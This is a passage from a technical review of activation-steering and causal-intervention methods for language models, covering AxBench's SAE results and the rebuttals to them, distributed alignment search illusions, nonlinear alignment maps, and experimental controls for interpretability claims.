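Wu and colleagues steered with the SAEs by adding the latent's decoder vector. Clamping the latent instead, as Anthropic's researchers had done, lowered the average score from 0.165 to 0.088. For the 2B model, they used SAEs trained on the base model to steer the instruction-tuned version. This mismatch doesn't seem to be the main problem, because the SAEs scored about the same on the 9B model, for which Gemma Scope includes SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned version.

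### Bad labels or bad directions?

The detection results help explain the SAEs' low scores. In this test, a method has to distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Some of the texts without the concept are near-misses that use a related word in another sense, such as a mention of a river bank when the concept is about banking. AUROC is the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher detection score than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

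The SAEs scored only 0.695 when using the latent that the concept's label came from. This is a poor result for the labels, which are supposed to describe what activates those latents. When Wu and colleagues instead picked the latent that best separated the training examples, regardless of its label, the score rose to 0.917. So for many concepts, the dictionary contains a latent that tracks the concept fairly well, but it isn't the one with the matching label.

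However, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, almost as high as 0.917, so vocabulary alone is mostly enough to tell these texts apart. A latent could therefore score well by responding to a few typical words, without representing the concept in any deeper sense.

The better-matched latents scored 0.157 at steering, slightly below the original latents, which suggests that wrong labels were not the only problem. Wu and colleagues chose these latents by how well they detect a concept, and good detectors can steer badly, as the linear probes did. The SAEs may therefore still contain latents that would have steered well but that neither selection method found.

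Another experiment in AxBench suggests why detection is easier than steering. Wu and colleagues trained a model to predict a concept's ReFT-r1 vector from its description, an early version of the idea behind HyperSteer. For unseen concepts at layer 20 of the 9B model, the predicted vectors detected concepts about as well as directly trained ones (0.965 against 0.966) but steered worse (0.466 against 0.630). Detection only requires texts with the concept to score higher along the direction than texts without it. Steering adds the whole vector to the activation, including any errors, which are multiplied by the steering strength.

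### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad and colleagues argued that AxBench had steered with the wrong latents. They repeated the test on the 9B model using only latents with a high output score, which measures whether amplifying a latent promotes the words its decoder vector points to.

| Latents or method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE in the new run, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
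| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues correctly describe the result as a nearly threefold improvement over AxBench, but the filter accounts for only part of it. At layer 31, the score had already risen from 0.140 to 0.387 before they removed any latents, which is three quarters of the total gain. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge might explain this initial rise. If so, ReFT-r1 might also have scored higher in a new run, and its old score of 0.401 isn't a fair comparison. At layer 20, the filter produced most of the gain.

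Filtering out a latent also removes its concept from the test, because AxBench pairs each latent with one concept. The 0.470 at layer 31 is therefore an average over the remaining concepts, while ReFT-r1's 0.401 covers all 500. The output score is higher for latents that promote a clear set of words, and concepts of that kind may be easier for every method. Scoring ReFT-r1 on the remaining concepts alone would test this.

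Even so, the filter is useful. It takes one forward pass per latent and needs no labelled data, and scores generally rise with the threshold. But it can only identify latents that are unlikely to work. Someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose latent fails the filter still has to find another way to do it.

### The Stack Exchange rebuttal

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a more direct reply, with a title that reverses AxBench's subtitle. They tested the latents they had labelled with Stack Exchange tags from 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to law. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs, and steered layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B by clamping.

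On several forums, the average steering score came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, which was about 0.6 on this model, but prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random latents with their automatic labels and got scores in line with AxBench's, so the improvement doesn't come from a more generous test setup. This result also makes it harder to explain the high unfiltered scores that Arad and colleagues reported.

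The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it first appears, mainly because the concepts are different. AxBench sampled its concepts from a list of labels, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched through all the latents and tags for the pairs that fit best. A user who wants a particular concept can't pick whichever pair fits best. Their concepts, such as "dinosaur", "alcohol" and "poster", are also simpler than the ones LoRA was tested on, such as "Layout attributes in a UI design context". Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on AxBench's labels, as one would expect if the tags are easier. LoRA might well have scored higher on the tags too, but Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train it on them.

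Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the best of 20 strengths for each pair, while LoRA had no strength to adjust. Wu and colleagues had already chosen a strength for each concept separately in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen say it used one strength for all latents and present their method as a change. Choosing strengths separately therefore can't explain why the new SAE scores are higher than the old ones. A smaller difference is that Jørgensen and Hansen chose each strength from 15 answers at a time, not five, which makes a bad choice less likely.

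Some of the results also come from data that Jørgensen and Hansen used to design the method. They adjusted its settings to raise the judge's concept ratings at layer 32 on seven of the forums. They didn't use layer 17 for this, so its results are better evidence, and they also show a clear improvement. The method didn't transfer to Llama 3.1 8B, which they could not steer well with Llama Scope SAEs.

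In their most informative experiment, Jørgensen and Hansen restored the automatic labels of the latents that the tags had picked out. These latents still steered better than random ones, even without the output score filter. The judge was now using the same kind of label for both groups, so better wording can't explain the gap. Either the tags pick out latents with a clearer effect on the output, or they pick out latents whose automatic labels happen to be accurate.

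The rebuttal therefore shows that some SAE latents steer well towards concepts that people can name, and that AxBench's average understates how well the best latents steer. It doesn't show that SAEs match LoRA. Testing that would require training LoRA and ReFT-r1 on the Stack Exchange tags, which should be cheap, since AxBench's training data cost less than a cent per concept.

### Better training for the other methods

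Supervised steering has improved even more. The table below uses AxBench's concepts for the two Gemma models and 100 concepts for Qwen2.5-32B. Bao and colleagues collected most of these scores from earlier papers and added their own results for Qwen and for prompt-only vectors, which edit just four tokens of the prompt.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 |
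|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.777 | – |
| Trained vector, strength fixed at 1 in training | 0.072 | 0.024 | – |
| Trained vector, random strength in training | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Prompt-only vector, same loss as RePS | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

The third and fourth rows describe the same method, which trains a single vector to make the example texts more likely. In 2025 it came last, behind even linear probes. On the 9B model, choosing the vector's strength at random during training made it outperform LoReFT, so it came last in 2025 because of how Wu and colleagues had trained it.

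HyperSteer scored 0.934 on Gemma 2 9B on concepts that its hypernetwork hadn't seen in training, so its result isn't directly comparable with these scores. But it means that high scores no longer require a training run for each concept.

Prompting is still ahead on Gemma 2 9B, but the prompt-only vectors scored slightly higher on the other two models. The Qwen result is more interesting because prompting is much stronger on larger models, but the vectors lead by only 0.04, on 100 concepts. A user who can write the prompt has little reason to prefer a vector on these scores alone. The case for vectors is better when users might try to override the prompt, because prompting held up worst of all the methods when Bao and colleagues added requests to suppress the concept.

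None of these newer methods uses an SAE. On the same layer of the 9B model, the best SAE score from Arad and colleagues was 0.546, for selected latents.

### Wrong answers with good scores

AxBench's instruction rating measures only whether the answer is related to the instruction in topic. The judge is told to disregard how informative the answer is, so a wrong answer can get full marks. This problem matters more as the scores rise.

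Bao and colleagues tested steered models on school maths problems and measured accuracy and the AxBench score. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B solved 93.0% of the problems.

| Method on Gemma 2 9B | Problems solved (%) | AxBench score on the same problems |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 88.6 | 1.33 |
| RePS loss, vector on every token | 4.2 | 0.75 |
| RePS loss, prompt-only vector | 66.8 | 0.58 |

The vector applied to every token got a better AxBench score than the prompt-only vector, but it left the model almost unable to solve the problems. Gemma 2 2B showed the same pattern. On Qwen, the prompt-only vector was better on both measures.

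The judge can also misread plain text, as several of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples show. When they steered a model towards dinosaurs and asked it to name a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school, it proposed names for a "dinosaur-themed" channel. The judge gave this 2 out of 2 for following the instruction. When they steered towards "training" and asked for a house drawn in text characters, the model built the house out of the word "hypertrophy", meaning muscle growth, and the judge rated the concept 0. It also gave 0 for "Spain" to an answer containing a code comment in Spanish.

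Jørgensen and Hansen compared the judge with a group of Danish students, who rated some aspects more generously. They found no clear sign that the judge favours one steering method over another, but the sample was small. Random errors would mostly cancel out over 500 concepts. The gap in the instruction rating is more serious because it consistently helps methods that keep an answer on topic but damage its content.

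### Steering with a few hundred neurons

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, steered without a direction in the residual stream. Their method, DSI, adds fixed amounts to a small set of neurons spread over many layers. "Neuron" here means a single entry in the output of an attention head, before the model projects that output back into the residual stream. The method has three stages:

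1. For every neuron, it computes the difference a′ between the neuron's average activation on examples with the wanted behaviour and on examples without it.
2. It multiplies a′ by a gradient to estimate how much adding a′ would help, and starts with the n neurons that have the largest estimates.
3. It then repeatedly adjusts which neurons to edit and how strongly, for up to 50 steps, with all the current edits in place.

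The third stage is there because neurons interact. In one translation task, some of the neurons with the best estimates made the right answer less likely when edited individually. Ernst and colleagues tested DSI on 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, without giving the model instructions or examples. With 64 neurons, average accuracy was between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model and the type of task. Skipping the third stage lowered this to between 0.53 and 0.74.

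On AxBench's layer-20 concepts, DSI performed about as well as recent steering vectors when it could edit as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions (2,304 in the 2B model and 3,584 in the 9B model). Limiting it to 1,024 neurons made little difference. With 64 neurons, its scores were lower but still comparable to some of the original AxBench baselines.

This fits the finding by Arora and colleagues that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of SAE latents. A set of 64 neurons is also easier to inspect than a vector with thousands of entries. But the edit is sparse only at the point where DSI applies it, because the attention layer then projects its output back into the residual stream, where changing even one neuron can alter every dimension.

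### Control without an explanation

Prompting was the best method in AxBench's original results, and it involves no claim about where the model represents a concept. A high steering score therefore measures how well a method controls the model's output, and any insight into the model itself requires additional evidence.

Ernst and colleagues looked for such evidence in the neurons that DSI had chosen. They took 150 concepts that 256-neuron edits had steered successfully in the 9B model, and grouped them by how many neurons their edits shared. The groups mostly made sense. For example, one contained concepts related to science, and another contained concepts related to informal speech. DSI used no information about which concepts were related, so its choice of neurons seems to reflect something about the concepts' meaning.

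Ernst and colleagues also found 81 neurons that appeared in more than 80% of the edits, so at least a quarter of an average edit isn't specific to its concept. They think these neurons may support a general process for expressing concepts in text. Another possible explanation is that some of them just make Gemma write more like GPT-4o-mini, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept and Gemma wrote the ones without it, as in AxBench. Repeating the experiment with one model writing both sets would separate the two explanations. RePS already uses training pairs in which GPT-4o-mini wrote both responses.

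Low scores are just as hard to interpret. An SAE latent can score low because its label is wrong, even if it has a consistent effect on the text. Arad and colleagues' "primary" latent, for example, consistently made the model write "school", so it would fail a test for the concept "primary". A successful edit can also score 0 because the judge fails to detect the concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen describe SAE steering as "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for production use, but they consider it useful for checking labels. They labelled the alcohol latent by the posts that activate it, and clamping it made the model warn about drinking. The label therefore describes both what activates the latent and what the latent can cause, which most automatic labels don't. Testing whether the model relies on this latent when it brings up alcohol without steering would require an ablation.

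## How a successful intervention can mislead

An edit can change a model's output exactly as predicted even if the unedited model never uses the edited direction. It can also succeed because the search for the edit was flexible enough to fit almost anything, because it put the model into a state that no input produces, or because the test prompts were too similar. Because these problems have different causes, a check that catches one can miss another.

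### A direction the model doesn't normally use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that distributed alignment search (DAS) can find a subspace that controls the output through a route the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first tracks a concept but has no effect on later layers. The second affects the output but is 0 on every input. Replacing the whole base vector, (−1, 0), with the source vector, (1, 0), doesn't change the output, because the second coordinate stays at 0.

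Now suppose we replace only the base's coordinate along the direction R = (1, 1)/√2 with the source's. The base's coordinate is −0.71 and the source's is 0.71, so the edit moves the base by 1.41 along R. This adds (1, 1) and gives the edited vector (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes. Swapping the base and source gives (0, −1), which pushes the output the other way. Someone who saw only these results would conclude that R stores the concept.

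Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate "causally disconnected" and the second "dormant". Exchanging either one alone doesn't change the output. Exchanging the component along R does, because R differs between the inputs through the first coordinate and affects the output through the second. If R lies at an angle θ to the first axis, the exchange sets the second coordinate to sin 2θ, which is largest at 45 degrees. Training that rewards a large effect will therefore favour an equal mixture of the two.

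An MLP's hidden layer has many dimensions available for such mixtures. In GPT-2 small it has 3,072 neurons, which the model projects down to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation are disconnected, although they still vary with the input. Makelov and colleagues argue that if one component writes a feature to the residual stream and a later one reads it, every MLP layer in between is likely to contain a direction that seems to carry the feature. They also found such a direction after replacing an MLP's weights with random matrices, and it had a stronger effect than the one found with the original weights.

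Their main experiment used indirect object identification, where GPT-2 small must name the person who received something. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups but contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in this MLP and one in the residual stream just after it. They then swapped the activations along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names.

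The table shows how much each exchange reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference in log-odds. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

| What the researchers exchanged | Reduction in preference (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Only the part of it that can affect later layers | 13.5 | 0.2 |
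| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Only the part of it that three key later heads read | 127.5 | 63.1 |

The MLP results resemble the two-dimensional example. Intervening along the learned direction removes almost half of the preference, although exchanging the whole activation slightly strengthens it. Most of the effect disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed. The direction learned in the residual stream passes the same test, so DAS can find genuine directions. Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS in the residual stream because everything that earlier layers have computed for a token passes through it.

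Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates. Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, for example by making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also showed that, over a range of layers, these edits are close to ROME's. ROME is a method that changes facts by adding a rank-1 matrix to an MLP's output weights. The similarity may explain why ROME can change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it.

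### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these directions illusions. They argue that the test for disconnected parts also rejects genuine directions, and give an example using a small network from Makelov and colleagues. The network copies its input x. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The third coordinate carries the value from input to output, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should count as genuine.

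But part of (0, 0, 1) lies in directions that the output weights ignore, and removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, exchanging along (0, 0, 1) gives the correct output, 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that exchanging along (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives only 1.8, so (0, 0, 1) appears to fail the test even though it is the genuine direction.

This counterexample doesn't work as stated. An exchange needs a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.45. Makelov and colleagues' test rescales it to length 1, after which the exchange gives 5 and the genuine direction passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but it makes the discrepancy smaller. However, the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the rescaled test. Because the network has only one output, removing the ignored part of any direction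 leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1). The small network therefore can't show whether the test is reliable.

They are right more generally that activations normally vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so a genuine representation can lie partly in those directions. But an effect that depends on that part of the representation should cause suspicion.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they count as finding nothing. When they repeated the experiment, intervening in the MLP again changed about 4% of the answers, and intervening in the residual stream changed 70%. They also note that the preference measure can show a large effect when no answer changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, half of the preference is gone, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov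 and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts half of the log-odds is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

In the experiment on facts, the edits changed the answers, but Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues say that such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer and probably wouldn't work for any other pair.

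Neither example meets every standard for a good DAS result. The name experiment rarely changed the answer, although it used many training pairs. The fact experiment did change the answer, but it trained on one pair at a time. Wu and colleagues are right that a researcher who requires high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new examples would have rejected both. But a result with high IIA could still have the same problem, because the mechanism behind it isn't inherently limited to small effects.

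The two groups also disagree about what the MLP contains. In the two-dimensional example, exchanging along (1, −1)/√2 gives (0, −1), which is the opposite of the effect of exchanging along R. One could therefore say the layer stores the concept twice, with effects that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because it would have to be true of many MLP layers, including one with random weights. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported example as a discovery about hidden causal structure.

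Whether R is misleading depends partly on the question. R is a correct answer if we want to know which edits can control the output, but it misleads us about how the unedited model gets its answer, because the layer contributes nothing when the model runs normally. For representation fine-tuning, the problem matters mainly when someone treats a trained edit as evidence about the original model.

### When the map can fit any algorithm

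Replacing the rotation in DAS with a more flexible map could reveal variables that don't lie in a linear subspace, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the map, the test no longer shows anything. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite, as with all finite texts.
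- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The steps of the algorithm can be matched to the network's layers in order.
- The network solves the task.

If these conditions hold, for any algorithm that solves the task, some invertible map makes every interchange intervention give the predicted output.

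Roughly, this is because the map can treat each activation as an ID number for its input. Exchanging coordinates usually produces a combination that no single input would produce, so the map can send it to any activation that leads to the predicted answer. The map then works as a lookup table for the algorithm, and the exchange succeeds whether or not the network computes the algorithm's variables.

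Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find such maps in practice. They replaced the rotation with a reversible residual network (RevNet), which can be run backwards, and made it more flexible by adding layers or widening them. They first tried the equality task from the original DAS paper. With a rotation, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the equality variables were accessible. With a RevNet, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible map exceeded 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

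A map that exists in theory can still be too hard to learn. Even the RevNet scored about 50% for the rival algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object. It fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy but never exceeded 55% on a training set of 1.28 million.

Sutter and colleagues found more worrying results in language models. They used versions of Pythia with 31 to 410 million parameters and looked for a variable that records which of two orders the names appear in. With a RevNet, they reached 100% accuracy on models of every size with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet got nearly perfect scores throughout training. A high score with such a RevNet therefore gives no evidence that the model can do the task, let alone that it uses the proposed algorithm.

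These tests used new sentences, but the names in them also appeared in the training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the untrained model to the algorithm, which exposed the earlier alignment as false. On the trained model, the RevNet still scored 100%, and a rotation did reasonably well.

The rotation's accuracy on the 410-million-parameter model also rose along with the model's own performance during training. This fits the intuition that linear maps are more trustworthy than flexible ones, which Sutter and colleagues share but say they can't justify formally. However, the rotation sometimes scored higher than the model itself, and DAS with a rotation had already scored above chance on some untrained networks in earlier work, so it can mislead too.

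It isn't clear how much one loses by using only linear maps. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, although there are examples in small recurrent networks. This is a weak reason to prefer linear maps, because researchers have mostly searched with linear methods. The nonlinear extensions of DAS in the BlackboxNLP shared task need the same checks on untrained models and new entities before their higher scores can count as better localisation.

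Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are less prone to this problem because their training doesn't use the algorithm's predictions. Only the later selection of latents can overfit, which is still a risk when there are few labelled examples.

### Activations that no input produces

In the two-dimensional example, the edited vector (0, 1) is unlike any activation the model produces on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside their natural distribution. Researchers usually assume the edited states are realistic for the model, often without testing this.

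Whether the departure matters depends on how later layers respond to it. The small network that copies its input shows both possibilities. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, exchanging the third coordinate turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 5). No input gives this activation, because the first and third coordinates are always equal on real inputs, but the mismatch is harmless because the first coordinate doesn't affect the output. Exchanging along the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1). Both edits give an output of 5, but the latter works only because it activates the second coordinate, which is 0 on every real input.

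Wu and colleagues write that interchange interventions stay within the range of activations that inputs produce. Exchanging the whole vector does, but exchanging a subspace may not. Suppose a model stores the days of the week on a circle of radius 1, with one day at (1, 0) and another at about (0, 1). Replacing the first coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which represents no day. The reverse exchange gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Both results combine coordinate values that inputs produce separately but not together.

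Clamping an SAE latent can take an activation far outside its normal range, because the researcher chooses the value. Arad and colleagues, for example, used a tenfold amplification to compute their output score. Jørgensen and Hansen applied their clamp values at every token, although most latents are normally active on only a small share of tokens. Even if a latent sometimes reaches the clamped value, the model may never have processed a text in which the latent has that value at every token.

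A strong edit also weakens the rest of the activation. Before a layer reads the residual stream, a transformer normally rescales it to a roughly fixed length. Suppose an activation has length 100, and clamping adds a perpendicular vector of length 300. The result has length 316, so rescaling shrinks the original contents to 32% of their usual size. This could be one reason strong steering can leave a model fluent and on topic but unable to solve maths problems. It also makes the result hard to interpret, since the model may change its answer because the concept is stronger or because everything else is weaker.

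An edit that produces an unnatural activation can still be informative. Testing whether a model represents two things separately often requires changing one without the other in a way that real inputs never do. For example, setting the carry to 0 in 17+25 creates a state that no input can produce, because 7+5 always carries.

It makes more sense to limit how far the edited activations depart from natural ones and to check whether the effect depends on that departure. *Addressing divergent representations* partly does this by adding a loss term that targets the causal subspaces. In synthetic tasks, the term made interventions work better outside the training distribution. Those tasks are much simpler than open-ended steering, where researchers often choose the steering strength by its effect on the text without measuring how unusual the activations become.

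### Effects that don't carry over to other inputs

An edit's average effect depends on which prompts it is tested on. Suppose an edit changes the answer on 90% of short prompts but only 10% of long ones. If 80% of the test prompts are short, the edit succeeds 74% of the time. If only 20% of prompts in actual use are short, the same edit succeeds 26% of the time.

The theory of transportability studies when a causal effect measured in one setting applies in another. In the simplest case, the effect differs between known groups of inputs but stays the same within each group. The average effect in a new setting is then

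Σ (effect in group g) × (share of group g in the new setting)

where the sum runs over the groups. This requires knowing which differences matter and having tested every group. If none of the test prompts were long, no calculation based on the short ones would reveal the 10% success rate.

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should state such assumptions explicitly. They cite earlier studies in which edited facts reverted when someone paraphrased the question, steering vectors had the wrong strength on unfamiliar inputs, and probes failed when the data changed. In the papers they reviewed, researchers often tested a single distribution of prompts and then described the result too generally.

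More data of the same kind may not help. If every positive review in the training set is about films and every negative one is about restaurants, a direction for sentiment and a direction for topic fit equally well. The learned edit may mix the two and then fail on a positive restaurant review. Sparse shift autoencoders, which Joshi and colleagues discuss as a possible improvement, are trained on pairs of texts that differ in several concepts. Under certain assumptions, they provably recover the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But they can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together.

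Some researchers, including Nanda, have proposed a more practical standard, which is to judge methods by how well they do on a task that resembles the real goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the substitute task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass this task but fail at the real goal. This objection is strong against relying on a single benchmark but much weaker against testing on many varied tasks, which is also how a researcher would check Joshi and colleagues' assumptions. Their position paper includes no experiment on whether the theory can predict where an edit will fail, which they list as an open question.

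The evidence on whether DAS results transfer is mixed. The price alignments in Alpaca held up on new kinds of prompt, but Makelov and colleagues found that DAS could overfit when the training data contained only a few names. Researchers therefore have to test whether each result transfers.

### Controls, and what would count against a claim

The table lists controls for these problems. The last column gives the result that should make a researcher withdraw or narrow the claim.

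| Control | Problem it addresses | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the whole activation of the same component | Unused routes | The whole exchange does nothing, although the learned subspace has a large effect |
| Exchange a random subspace of equal rank | Effects that almost any edit would have | The random subspace scores about as high as the learned one |
| Repeat the search on an untrained model | Maps that are too flexible | The untrained model reaches a similar score on new examples |
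| Test on held-out entities and templates | Memorisation and narrow test data | The score falls to its baseline |
| Measure unrelated attributes | Edits that change too much | The city's language changes along with its continent |
| Vary the strength of the edit | Unnatural activations | The effect appears only beyond the natural range, or only once the text deteriorates |
| Compare removal with addition | Control that the model doesn't rely on | Adding the direction produces the behaviour, but removing it changes nothing |

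A random subspace is a fairly weak control for DAS. DAS optimizes its subspace, so almost any trained subspace should beat a random one. An untrained model is a harder test because the researcher runs the same search on it. For an SAE, a useful control is to edit other latents that are active about as often. A researcher can also repeat the experiment with a second SAE trained with a different random seed, since many latents depend on the seed.

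Testing on held-out data can rule out memorisation only if the data differ from the training data in whatever the map could have memorised. Sutter and colleagues' false alignments still worked on new sentences but failed when the names were new. The illusory MLP direction worked even with new names and templates, so passing this test doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction.

Comparing removal with addition doesn't reliably detect an unused route either. In the two-dimensional example, removing the component along R turns (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5). This also activates the dormant coordinate and changes the output, so R looks both necessary and sufficient. Exchanging the whole activation has no effect, which would reveal the problem.

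When adding a direction produces a behaviour but removing the direction doesn't stop it, the researcher should usually narrow the claim instead of dropping it. The direction can still be useful for controlling the output, and the model may have a backup copy of the information. To check for a backup, the researcher can remove the other candidate directions at the same time and see whether the behaviour disappears.
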